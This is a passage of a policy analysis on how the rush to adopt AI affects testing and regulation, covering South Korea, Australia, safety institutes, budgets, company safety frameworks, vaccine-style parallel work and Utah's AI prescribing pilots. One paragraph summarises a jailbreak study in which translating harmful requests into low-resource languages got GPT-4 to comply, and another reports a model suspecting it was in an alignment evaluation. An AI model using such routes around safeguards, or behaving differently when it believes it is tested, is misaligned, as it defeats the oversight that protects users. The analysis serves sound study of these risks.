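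The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation" and says the grace period will reduce the initial burden on businesses. It has set up a help desk and issued guidelines on which systems count as high-impact. Kim Kyeong-man, the official responsible for AI policy, said the law was "not about boasting that we are the first in the world", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The cloud company AWS, which sells AI services and so benefits from lighter enforcement, has praised the choice of guidance before punishment as an example for other countries, as 심 (2026) reported in October in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*.

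Suspending the fines probably makes little difference, since a large company would hardly notice $20,000. Suspending investigations matters more, because the ministry will learn little about which companies followed the rules, and it would need that information to decide whether to extend the grace period past January 2027.

Measures to promote AI were not delayed. Public bodies have had to give AI products and services priority consideration since July 21, 2026, when companies were still disputing which systems count as high-impact, according to 장. Officials therefore have a legal reason to buy AI sooner, while the regulator generally isn't investigating it.

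Other laws still apply during the grace period. Under the Basic Act alone, a company whose AI turned ordinary photographs into sexual images would at most have to label them and pay the small fine. But under South Korea's law on sexual violence, people who make such images in order to distribute them already face up to five years in prison. Min expects most meaningful oversight of AI to come from the privacy law, whose regulator is used to enforcing it.

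### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia dropped a plan for mandatory AI guardrails before it became law. In September 2024 the government proposed ten guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the plan until the government had checked existing law for gaps. In the *National AI Plan* of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators instead.

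Australians lost no existing protections, and the government promised A$29.9 million for a new AI safety institute. An institute can find a dangerous fault but usually can't make a company fix it. The institute only partly replaces the mandatory guardrails, because those guardrails would have required companies to do their own testing.

The Australian and Korean decisions are harder to count as erosion than the European one. The EU postponed duties that companies already had to prepare for, while South Korea introduced duties with weak enforcement and Australia decided not to introduce any. In all three, companies had fewer enforceable duties in 2026 than originally planned, though South Korea still had more AI rules than in 2025.

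### Safety institutes under new names

Britain started the first government institute for testing advanced AI in 2023, as a task force with £100 million. In February 2025 Britain renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The institute also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The United States renamed its own institute a few months later and also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

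The British institute gave up its work on bias but kept its tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It also added a team on criminal uses such as fraud and child abuse. A benefits office, however, may need to know about bias more than about biological weapons. The institute still gets access to frontier models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

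Joint statements by governments also provide evidence of a retreat. In June 2025 the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI for prosperity, and Kraus found that it did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had agreed on a code of conduct that covered testing for biological threats. It is easy to read too much into the omission, because a statement on prosperity would not normally include test plans, and no government stopped a test because of it.

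In a plan from the same month, NATO wanted its members to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, to "win the technology adoption race". NATO accepted in the plan's summary that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part" of rapid adoption. Few official documents state so openly that a race justifies taking more risk, though the plan covers new technologies in general, not only AI.

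Kraus attributes the change of tone mainly to the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation, followed by competition with China, lobbying and AI's commercial success. France had changed its position well before Trump's election. Kraus also lists activity that continued, such as an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes and joint testing by several countries, but considers it increasingly the exception.

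By late 2026 some leaders had changed their tone again. On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that includes independent checks. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now his call places no new duty on companies in Britain. Safety is better judged by how many systems an institute tested, whether it saw them before release, and what happened when it found a fault. An institute's name or the wording of a speech is weak evidence in either direction.

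### How little of the money goes to safety

India approved its national AI mission in March 2024 with a separate budget line for "safe and trusted AI". Canada's April 2024 budget included money for a national AI safety institute. Both governments published the figures.

| | India (crore rupees) | Canada (million Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 10,372 | 2,400 |
| Computing power | 4,563 | 2,000 |
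| Safety line | 20.5 | 50 |
| Safety share of the whole | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Safety share without computing power | 0.35% | 12.5% |

India set aside about 205 million rupees ($2.5 million) for five years. Britain's first task force had about 50 times as much.

The last row matters because a large order for chips lowers safety's share of the budget even if no tests are cut. Spending on computing power explains most of Canada's low share, but India's is still very low when that spending is excluded.

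The ratio may also leave out some safety spending. India's safety budget line mainly pays for research and tools, such as methods for detecting deepfakes or removing bias, and teams that build applications may pay for testing from another line. A ministry that buys a chatbot may also pay to evaluate it from its ordinary budget. But governments don't always spend what they announce. Canada set aside another C$5.1 million for an office to enforce a planned AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament.

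These shares therefore can't show erosion, which would require a fall over time, and India's share was tiny from the beginning. Testing whether haste reduces safety spending would require yearly figures for what each government spent on testing, including money inside other budget lines. Governments could start by recording those costs separately.

### Whether a buyer can rely on the developer's tests

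A small safety budget may be enough if someone else has already tested the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can spend far more on evaluating their models than a ministry can, and they can examine parts that customers never see. It would be wasteful for every buyer to check again whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the answer is nearly the same for all of them.

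How often a benefits assistant answers correctly depends on who is asking. Suppose a developer finds that its model answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 80% in a smaller language. If a tenth of the test questions are in the smaller language, the developer can truthfully report 93.5% overall. Even if the test contained no mistakes, a ministry that gets nine-tenths of its questions in that language should expect only 81.5%, an error rate of 18.5%, which is nearly three times the developer's 6.5%.

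Safeguards against misuse can also be weaker in languages other than English. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them in English. When the researchers tried each request in several languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, GPT-4 complied with 79% in at least one language. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and developers have known about the problem since then. In 2025 a network of government institutes published tests of two newer models in ten languages, including Korean, Malay and Telugu, and found a much smaller gap, with safeguards generally somewhat weaker outside English. The gap can therefore shrink, but a ministry whose language was not among the ten would still have to check how well the safeguards work in it.

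Local conditions matter even when the language is the same. In Nigeria, the medical AI recommended too many laboratory tests, a problem that a developer in a rich country would have had little reason to notice.

In safety engineering, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable for a particular use, and engineers then test whether the system stays below that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. No government has agreed on such limits for AI, and a general-purpose model has no single use to set one for. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that developers have set their own standards instead, borrowing terms such as "safety case" while weakening their meaning, and that talk of an arms race helps them justify this.

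Their paper makes an argument about American military AI and doesn't measure how often developers' tests miss faults. But its historical part applies more widely, because Starr worked out his limits during the nuclear arms race, when the fear of falling behind was at least as strong as it is now. A buyer can also apply the paper's main point without settling the dispute about developers. For example, a ministry can decide how many wrong refusals of a benefit it would tolerate, which the developer can't decide for it.

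Lawmakers differ on how much to require of organizations that use AI systems. Under South Korea's draft decree, a company that uses someone else's AI needs no separate measures if the developer has met its obligations, according to Min. This avoids duplicate work but assumes that the developer's tests cover the customer's use. The European Union kept the requirement that certain users, including public bodies, assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights where they use it, though the Omnibus postponed this, along with other duties, to December 2027. These users may reuse parts of a data-protection assessment, and EDRi fears that some will treat this as a way to skip the rest of the rights assessment.

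### What national models publish

A state that builds its own model can't rely on a frontier developer's tests. If it starts from an open-weight model, further training may weaken the original developer's safeguards. National developers therefore have to test their own models, and their practice varies widely.

The notes for several versions of Singapore's SEA-LION state that nobody has aligned the models for safety, and advise users to do their own safety training. This is honest, and a skilled company can follow the advice, but a small agency that chose the model because it handles Thai or Tamil may not be able to. The team also publishes results on a regional benchmark that includes detecting toxic text, but that is a different skill from refusing to help with a crime.

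LG AI Research did more for K-EXAONE, its model for the South Korean government's sovereign AI project. The model's technical report from early 2026 includes a safety test based on a list of general risks and Korean sensitivities. Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus also came with published results on bias, toxicity and harmful requests. The developers ran all these tests themselves, so the results are less independent than a government institute's would be.

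The Basic Act's rules for the largest models did not require LG to do this. Those rules apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. By LG's own figures, K-EXAONE took about 1.5 × 10²⁴, so South Korea could train a model with 60 times as many and still be below the threshold. The duties for high-impact AI could still apply to a company that used K-EXAONE in a hospital or for hiring, but during the grace period the ministry would generally not investigate whether the company had met them.

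## Firms outside the frontier

Companies also worry about being left behind, and many decide for themselves how carefully to test AI. Most only buy AI, while others build models that trail those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Buying before the value is clear

In a survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that "the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies" before they clearly understand the value, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025). The share was 69% in India, according to IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*. IBM ran the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2025, covering 33 countries and 24 industries, according to IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025).

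This wording is loose. "Some technologies" might not include AI, and an executive could agree whether they had done this once or did it every month.

IBM sells AI and advice on using it, so it gains if executives fear falling behind. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes in the foreword to an IBM report that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". But IBM also published results that should make a buyer hesitate. Only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return, and half of the executives surveyed said that rapid investment had left them with disconnected technology. In one chapter, IBM tells readers to ignore the fear of missing out.

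Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. At least 27% (64 − 37) therefore invest early out of fear but don't accept mistakes in exchange for speed. Neither figure measures testing. In another survey, IBM's *Profit-Driven CMOs See AI as Growth Driver* (2025), only 22% of organizations had clear guidelines for AI in automated decisions. That is little protection, but the figure doesn't show that hurry is the reason.

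### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized software company to show in more detail what happened to the company's checks when it sped up. The study followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the company's engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of completed pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review.

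The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. Output hardly changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The order probably helped indirectly, because many developers started using AI in the months after it. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but they think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. An order with a deadline is not a closing-window claim, so the study is better evidence about how speed affects checking than about whether fear causes speed.

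The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, even though the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. If the hurry had made the code much worse, that share should have risen. Developers also didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is good evidence that a company can double its output without a sudden drop in quality, at least if it has an unlimited AI budget and a lot of fairly new code.

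The safety margin did get thinner in another way:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 by April 2026. Among these, the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were commenting on more changes than before, but not enough to keep up. Engineers were as likely to review an AI-written change as another change by the same author in the same month, which suggests that the problem was the volume of code rather than a habit of approving AI's work without review.

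Thinner review also makes the reversal rate harder to interpret, because engineers reverse a change only if someone notices it is faulty. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and engineers catch and reverse half of them, giving a reversal rate of 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but engineers catch only a quarter, the reversal rate is still 2%, but uncaught faults have risen from 2% of changes to 6%.

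Some faults would escape this measure even with careful reviewers. A security hole in a login page may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it years later, and engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. But the AI reviewers may have caught faults that people would have missed. The company could find out by asking security specialists to examine a random sample of changes from before and after the order, without telling them which were which.

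Human review of code may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of their gap comes from differences that predate the tools. These organizations had no common target or deadline, which suggests that code that takes little effort to produce can strain review even when nobody has been told to hurry.

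### Who kept the Seoul promise

Companies that build models have made promises that outsiders can check. A group of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

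The research organization METR tracks the results. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 20 signatories, and by late 2025 their record was as follows:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks.
- Nine of the other 17 had done so: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.
- Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.
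- IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

About half of the companies trailing the three leaders kept the promise. Counting Meta and xAI as leaders changes little, since all five leaders would then have kept it, along with seven of the other 15 companies.

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other nine companies averaged 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. But G42, an Emirati company, got 24%, more than Google DeepMind. SaferAI, the nonprofit that did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework, so this result deserves some caution.

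A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%. Trailing companies have a late-mover advantage in safety because they can easily adopt what the leaders have worked out. Keeping safety promises is harder. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

### How they compare with the leaders

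The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026. The highest possible overall score is 4.3.

| Company | Seoul framework | Grade for risk testing | Grade for current harms | Overall score |
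|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Published | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Published | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Published | D+ | D- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Promised, not published | F | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | F | C- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Published | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Promised, not published | F | F | 0.33 |

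The three leaders release fairly detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Meta releases less, and the experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the experts little or nothing to assess.

Their models are sometimes better than this silence suggests. The grade for current harms draws on outside safety tests and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, well above Meta and only a little below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Mistral and DeepSeek did poorly on the outside tests.

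The index also favors companies that cooperate with the institute. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence. All three leaders answered the survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Mistral may also have a framework the public can't see. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to give a framework to the AI Office.

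None of the nine companies ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none got a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Some of the clearest evidence in these documents that competition weakens safety promises comes from the leading companies. Race models would predict this, since those companies are competing for first place.

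### Why companies behind the leaders publish less

A small budget is a poor explanation for a firm's failure to publish a safety framework, though it could explain shallow testing. Magic and Cohere, both start-ups, published frameworks, while Samsung, which is far richer, covered only AI on its devices. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers behind the frontier that starts with cheap preliminary tests. Signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* had also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to the work.

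A shortage of safety staff doesn't explain the missing frameworks well either. The experts credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams, though neither has published a framework. xAI has published one, but the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Chinese rules also require Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to report certain incidents to the authorities, so officials may see some of their safety work that the public doesn't.

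Some companies doubt the risks. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings of extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", and that some large companies use them to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller rivals. Cohere's framework leaves out the danger of AI acting on its own because the company considers the research too immature. These doubts may be sincere, but they also suit a company that has little time or money for testing.

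A company can take the risks seriously and still believe that its own model is too weak to be dangerous. This is reasonable if a leading developer's tests show that a stronger model can't help someone build a weapon, because a weaker one probably can't either. But once a leading developer's model becomes dangerous, the best open-weight models may be only about three months behind, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has to retest often.

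To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare successive releases by the same company. They would need to know how many hours the company tested each release, which tests it dropped, how large its safety staff and budget were, and when its rivals launched their products.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Testing shrinks after a rival's launch, though staff and budget stay the same |
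| Small budget | Testing grows after the company raises money |
| Few safety staff | Testing grows after the company hires testers, and shrinks when they leave |
| Belief that weaker models are safer | Testing grows when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whatever rivals are doing |

The comparison should include the leading firms. If Anthropic and Mistral both cut their testing by a third after a rival's launch, the likely cause would be competition, not Mistral's position behind the frontier.

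## Whether a program can move fast and keep its tests

Some people who want governments to hurry with AI also want them to keep every test. They think haste and safety conflict only when a program saves time by cutting tests, and that it can usually save time elsewhere. Suppose a ministry spends 12 months building a system, then 6 months negotiating with the regional offices that will run it, then 6 months testing. If it negotiates while it builds, it can launch 6 months sooner and still test for 6 months.

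Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, is the best example of a program that moved fast and kept its tests. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, and public vaccinations began on December 14.

### What Operation Warp Speed did in parallel

Vaccine companies usually finish one step before they start the next, so that they don't risk people or money on a vaccine that has already failed. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes what changed:

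| Step | Usual practice | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before trials in people | At least half of the six companies started trials in people before finishing some of them |
| Trials in people | Three phases, often with months of review between them | Overlapping phases; one company reviewed its phase 2 data in 3 weeks instead of 6 months |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |
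| Safety follow-up before release | At least 6 months | About 2 months, with more afterward |

Early manufacturing saved time without putting patients at risk. A company normally waits for trial results before making millions of doses, because it would have to throw them away if the vaccine failed. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the Defense Department took on that risk for Moderna by agreeing to pay $1.2 billion for 100 million doses in installments as the company met milestones, even before the drug regulator, the FDA, authorized the vaccine. Pfizer took the risk itself, since it would receive its $1.95 billion only after authorization, as it delivered the doses. The government also planned distribution in advance, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020). The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, and vaccinations began three days later.

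Pfizer and Moderna kept the large final trials for their COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, while such trials usually have several hundred to several thousand. A larger trial can also finish sooner, because researchers have to wait until enough participants catch the disease, and twice as many participants reach that number in about half the time. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, a reduction of about 95%.

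More participants can't show what happens to people after six months, however, and the program did shorten follow-up before release. The FDA says that most side effects appear within a month and a half, so two months of follow-up covered the most important period. Some harms are too rare for any trial to find. Severe allergic reactions occurred about 11 times per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Researchers gave roughly 44,000 doses in its trial, so they could expect about half a case, however long they waited. Monitoring after release found these reactions.

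Moderna's contract also had the kind of deadline that can weaken testing. The company would earn an extra $3 a dose, or $300 million in all, if it got its vaccine authorized by January 31, 2021. But the FDA made that decision, and it wanted clear evidence from the final trial first.

### What an AI program can copy

A ministry can train staff, connect databases and order computers while a pilot is running. If the system fails, some of this work will be wasted, but it will not have harmed anyone.

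Few governments can spend on that scale. The United States had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, nearly three times South Korea's AI budget for 2026, and much of it paid for vaccines that might have failed. A country that follows the World Bank's advice to adopt existing tools before building its own needs far less money and could probably afford to try out two suppliers at once.

The clear result of the vaccine trials is harder to copy. Researchers could count who fell ill, but a ministry testing an AI textbook has to decide what counts as success and may need a school year to measure it. Vaccine companies also had experience with similar products, and one had done more than ten animal safety studies on vaccines made with the same technology.

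Warp Speed also had a regulator that could reject a vaccine. Many AI programs have none, or one that is not yet using its powers, like South Korea's during the grace period. AI systems also change more easily than vaccines. If a supplier replaces the model after the pilot, the ministry may have to repeat part of the test.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, the American state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The state temporarily relaxes its rules for one company and one use. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

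| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

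To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company stays at its current stage if it misses a target. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to approving every prescription. The AI can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and it can't treat minors, pregnant women or people with severe acne. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

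In Utah, the number of patients and the targets are fixed, but the date of the next stage can move. This design delays patients little, because they get treatment during the test. South Korea's AI textbooks had a fixed launch date, and their trial shrank.

The numbers are small, though. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild. A welfare ministry that accepted the same uncertainty for a million claims could overlook serious errors in up to about 6,000 of them.

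Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, had already criticized Utah's approach in May, saying that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month in the last stage, and five have a fault that no patient notices. Physicians who reviewed a random 10% would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Over three months, the chance of missing every faulty prescription falls to 21%, so the physicians would probably find the problem, but only after more patients had received faulty prescriptions.

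Utah had moved too fast with an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after the system was in use, and in April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state had saved time by not consulting people who could have spotted problems. The state continued the pilot, but the board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

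The results changed the Doctronic pilot. The company could originally qualify for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and a physician or other licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the system helped patients.

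### When a pilot is worth the delay

A pilot can prevent an expensive failure, but a window may close while it is running. A ministry can compare the two with six numbers. The values here are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the untested system fails | 20% |
| r | Share of failures that a pilot would catch in time | 60% |
| C | Cost of a failure | €50 million |
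| p | Chance that the window closes during the pilot | Unknown |
| L | Loss if it does | €20 million |
| K | Cost of the pilot, including benefits that people miss while they wait | €1 million |

The pilot is worth doing if

qrC > pL + K.

The left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × €50 million, or €6 million. The right side is €20 million × p, plus €1 million. The two sides are equal when p is 25%, so the ministry should run the pilot if the chance that the window closes during it is below 25%.

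Even if a window will close within three years, the chance p that it closes during a pilot can be below 25%. If the window is equally likely to close in any month of those three years, p is 6/36, or 17%, for a six-month pilot and 33% for a twelve-month pilot. A shorter pilot may therefore be the better choice even if it catches fewer faults.

How much a pilot delays the launch also depends on whether the ministry can do its other preparation at the same time. Suppose the window is equally likely to close at any point between 12 and 18 months from now, the range in Snabe's warning to Europe, and the ministry needs nine months of other preparation. If it runs a six-month pilot first, it will launch after 15 months, with a 50% chance of being too late. If it prepares during the pilot, it can launch after nine months, before the window can close. Warp Speed also saved time by running steps in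 parallel.

A ministry can also change these costs through its contract. Suppose the €50 million consists of €10 million for the system and €40 million for repairs and harm to the public. Signing now secures the price and the chips, so the ministry loses only €3 million if the window closes during the pilot. A break point, the right to cancel after the pilot, costs another €1 million. With staged payment, the ministry doesn't owe the €10 million until the system passes.

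| Contract | Saving from the pilot (qrC) | L | K | Pilot pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign after the pilot | €6 million | €20 million | €1 million | 25% |
| Sign now, no right to cancel | €1 million | €3 million | €1 million | Never pays |
| Sign now, break point, full price in advance | €4.8 million | €3 million | €2 million | 93% |
| Sign now, break point, staged payment | €6 million | €3 million | €2 million | Always pays |

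If the contract has no right to cancel, we assume that the ministry can use the pilot only to fix small faults, so r falls from 60% to 10%. If the contract has the break point but no staged payment, canceling saves €40 million instead of €50 million, because the supplier keeps the price.

The Warp Speed contracts contained similar clauses. If Pfizer stopped developing its vaccine because of safety problems, the government could end the agreement at no cost. It could also end Moderna's contract if the vaccine failed to get authorization. A small country buying chips may not get such terms, since a supplier with many waiting customers can sell to someone else. South Korea's computing center attracted no bidders until the ministry improved the terms for companies.

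The formula can also favor launching without a pilot. If a museum's chatbot gives wrong opening hours, the museum can correct it the same day, and C might be only €50,000. Even a €10,000 pilot would then be a waste, because it would save just €6,000 on average. For South Korea's AI textbooks, the formula strongly favors a pilot. Nobody had identified a window that would close in 2025, so p was close to zero, and the government spent 1.2 trillion won. If a pilot had a 10% chance of saving half of that, it would have been worth 60 billion won.

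Nobody knows q, r or p precisely, and a ministry can choose values that justify a decision it has already made. It may also set C too low, because the public bears most of the harm. But people can still use the formula to see which number they disagree about.

### The window for safety rules

People who want stricter rules for AI make closing-window claims too. A classic argument for these claims is the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the car, thought the most serious problem was dust from the roads.

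Governments can take this as a reason to regulate early, but early rules might have dealt only with the dust. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. His advice supports break points and staged launches at least as much as it supports early rules.

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI was changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions could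 adapt.

Guterres was clearer than President Lee about the date, but his argument had much the same gap. AI's speed is a reason to start soon, but it doesn't explain why a framework agreed in November 2027 would work and one agreed in 2029 would not. The year is a target, like South Korea's target for the metaverse, and Guterres won't have to meet it because his term ends on December 31, 2026. The United Nations would also gain influence from a global framework.

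His own examples are evidence against a single closing window. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account. The United States passed its first federal law on air safety in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. It began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people. These rules worked even though they came late, but people died before they were in place.

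Supporters of early rules can answer that AI might cause a disaster too large to learn from. The pilot formula also applies here if the choice is between adopting a safety rule now and studying it for a year. Then q is the chance that the rule fails as written, C is the cost of a bad rule, and L is the harm if a disaster occurs during that year. With L at €1 billion and the other values unchanged, governments should adopt the rule now if the chance of such a disaster is above 0.5%.

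But with a large enough L, almost any hurry looks justified, including a rush to buy chips in the name of "national survival". American analysts made a similar mistake in the Cold War when they treated the worst case as a forecast. People who claim that a safety window is closing should therefore give evidence of what will close it, when, and how likely that is, just as people who sell data centers should.

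Some safety windows meet this standard. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a duty to test it has to apply before release, and that window closes separately for each model. The European Union's exemption for older systems also has an exact date, December 2, 2027, and each further postponement of the new duties would let more untested systems stay on the market.

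Rushed rules can also fail. The European Union adopted its duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards existed, and then had to postpone those duties. Countries can reduce this danger by starting with measures that would be useful even if Guterres's date is wrong. He wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, and to agree on common methods for evaluating AI. A ministry that buys a chatbot in 2027 could use the incident information and the evaluation methods whether or not a global framework exists.
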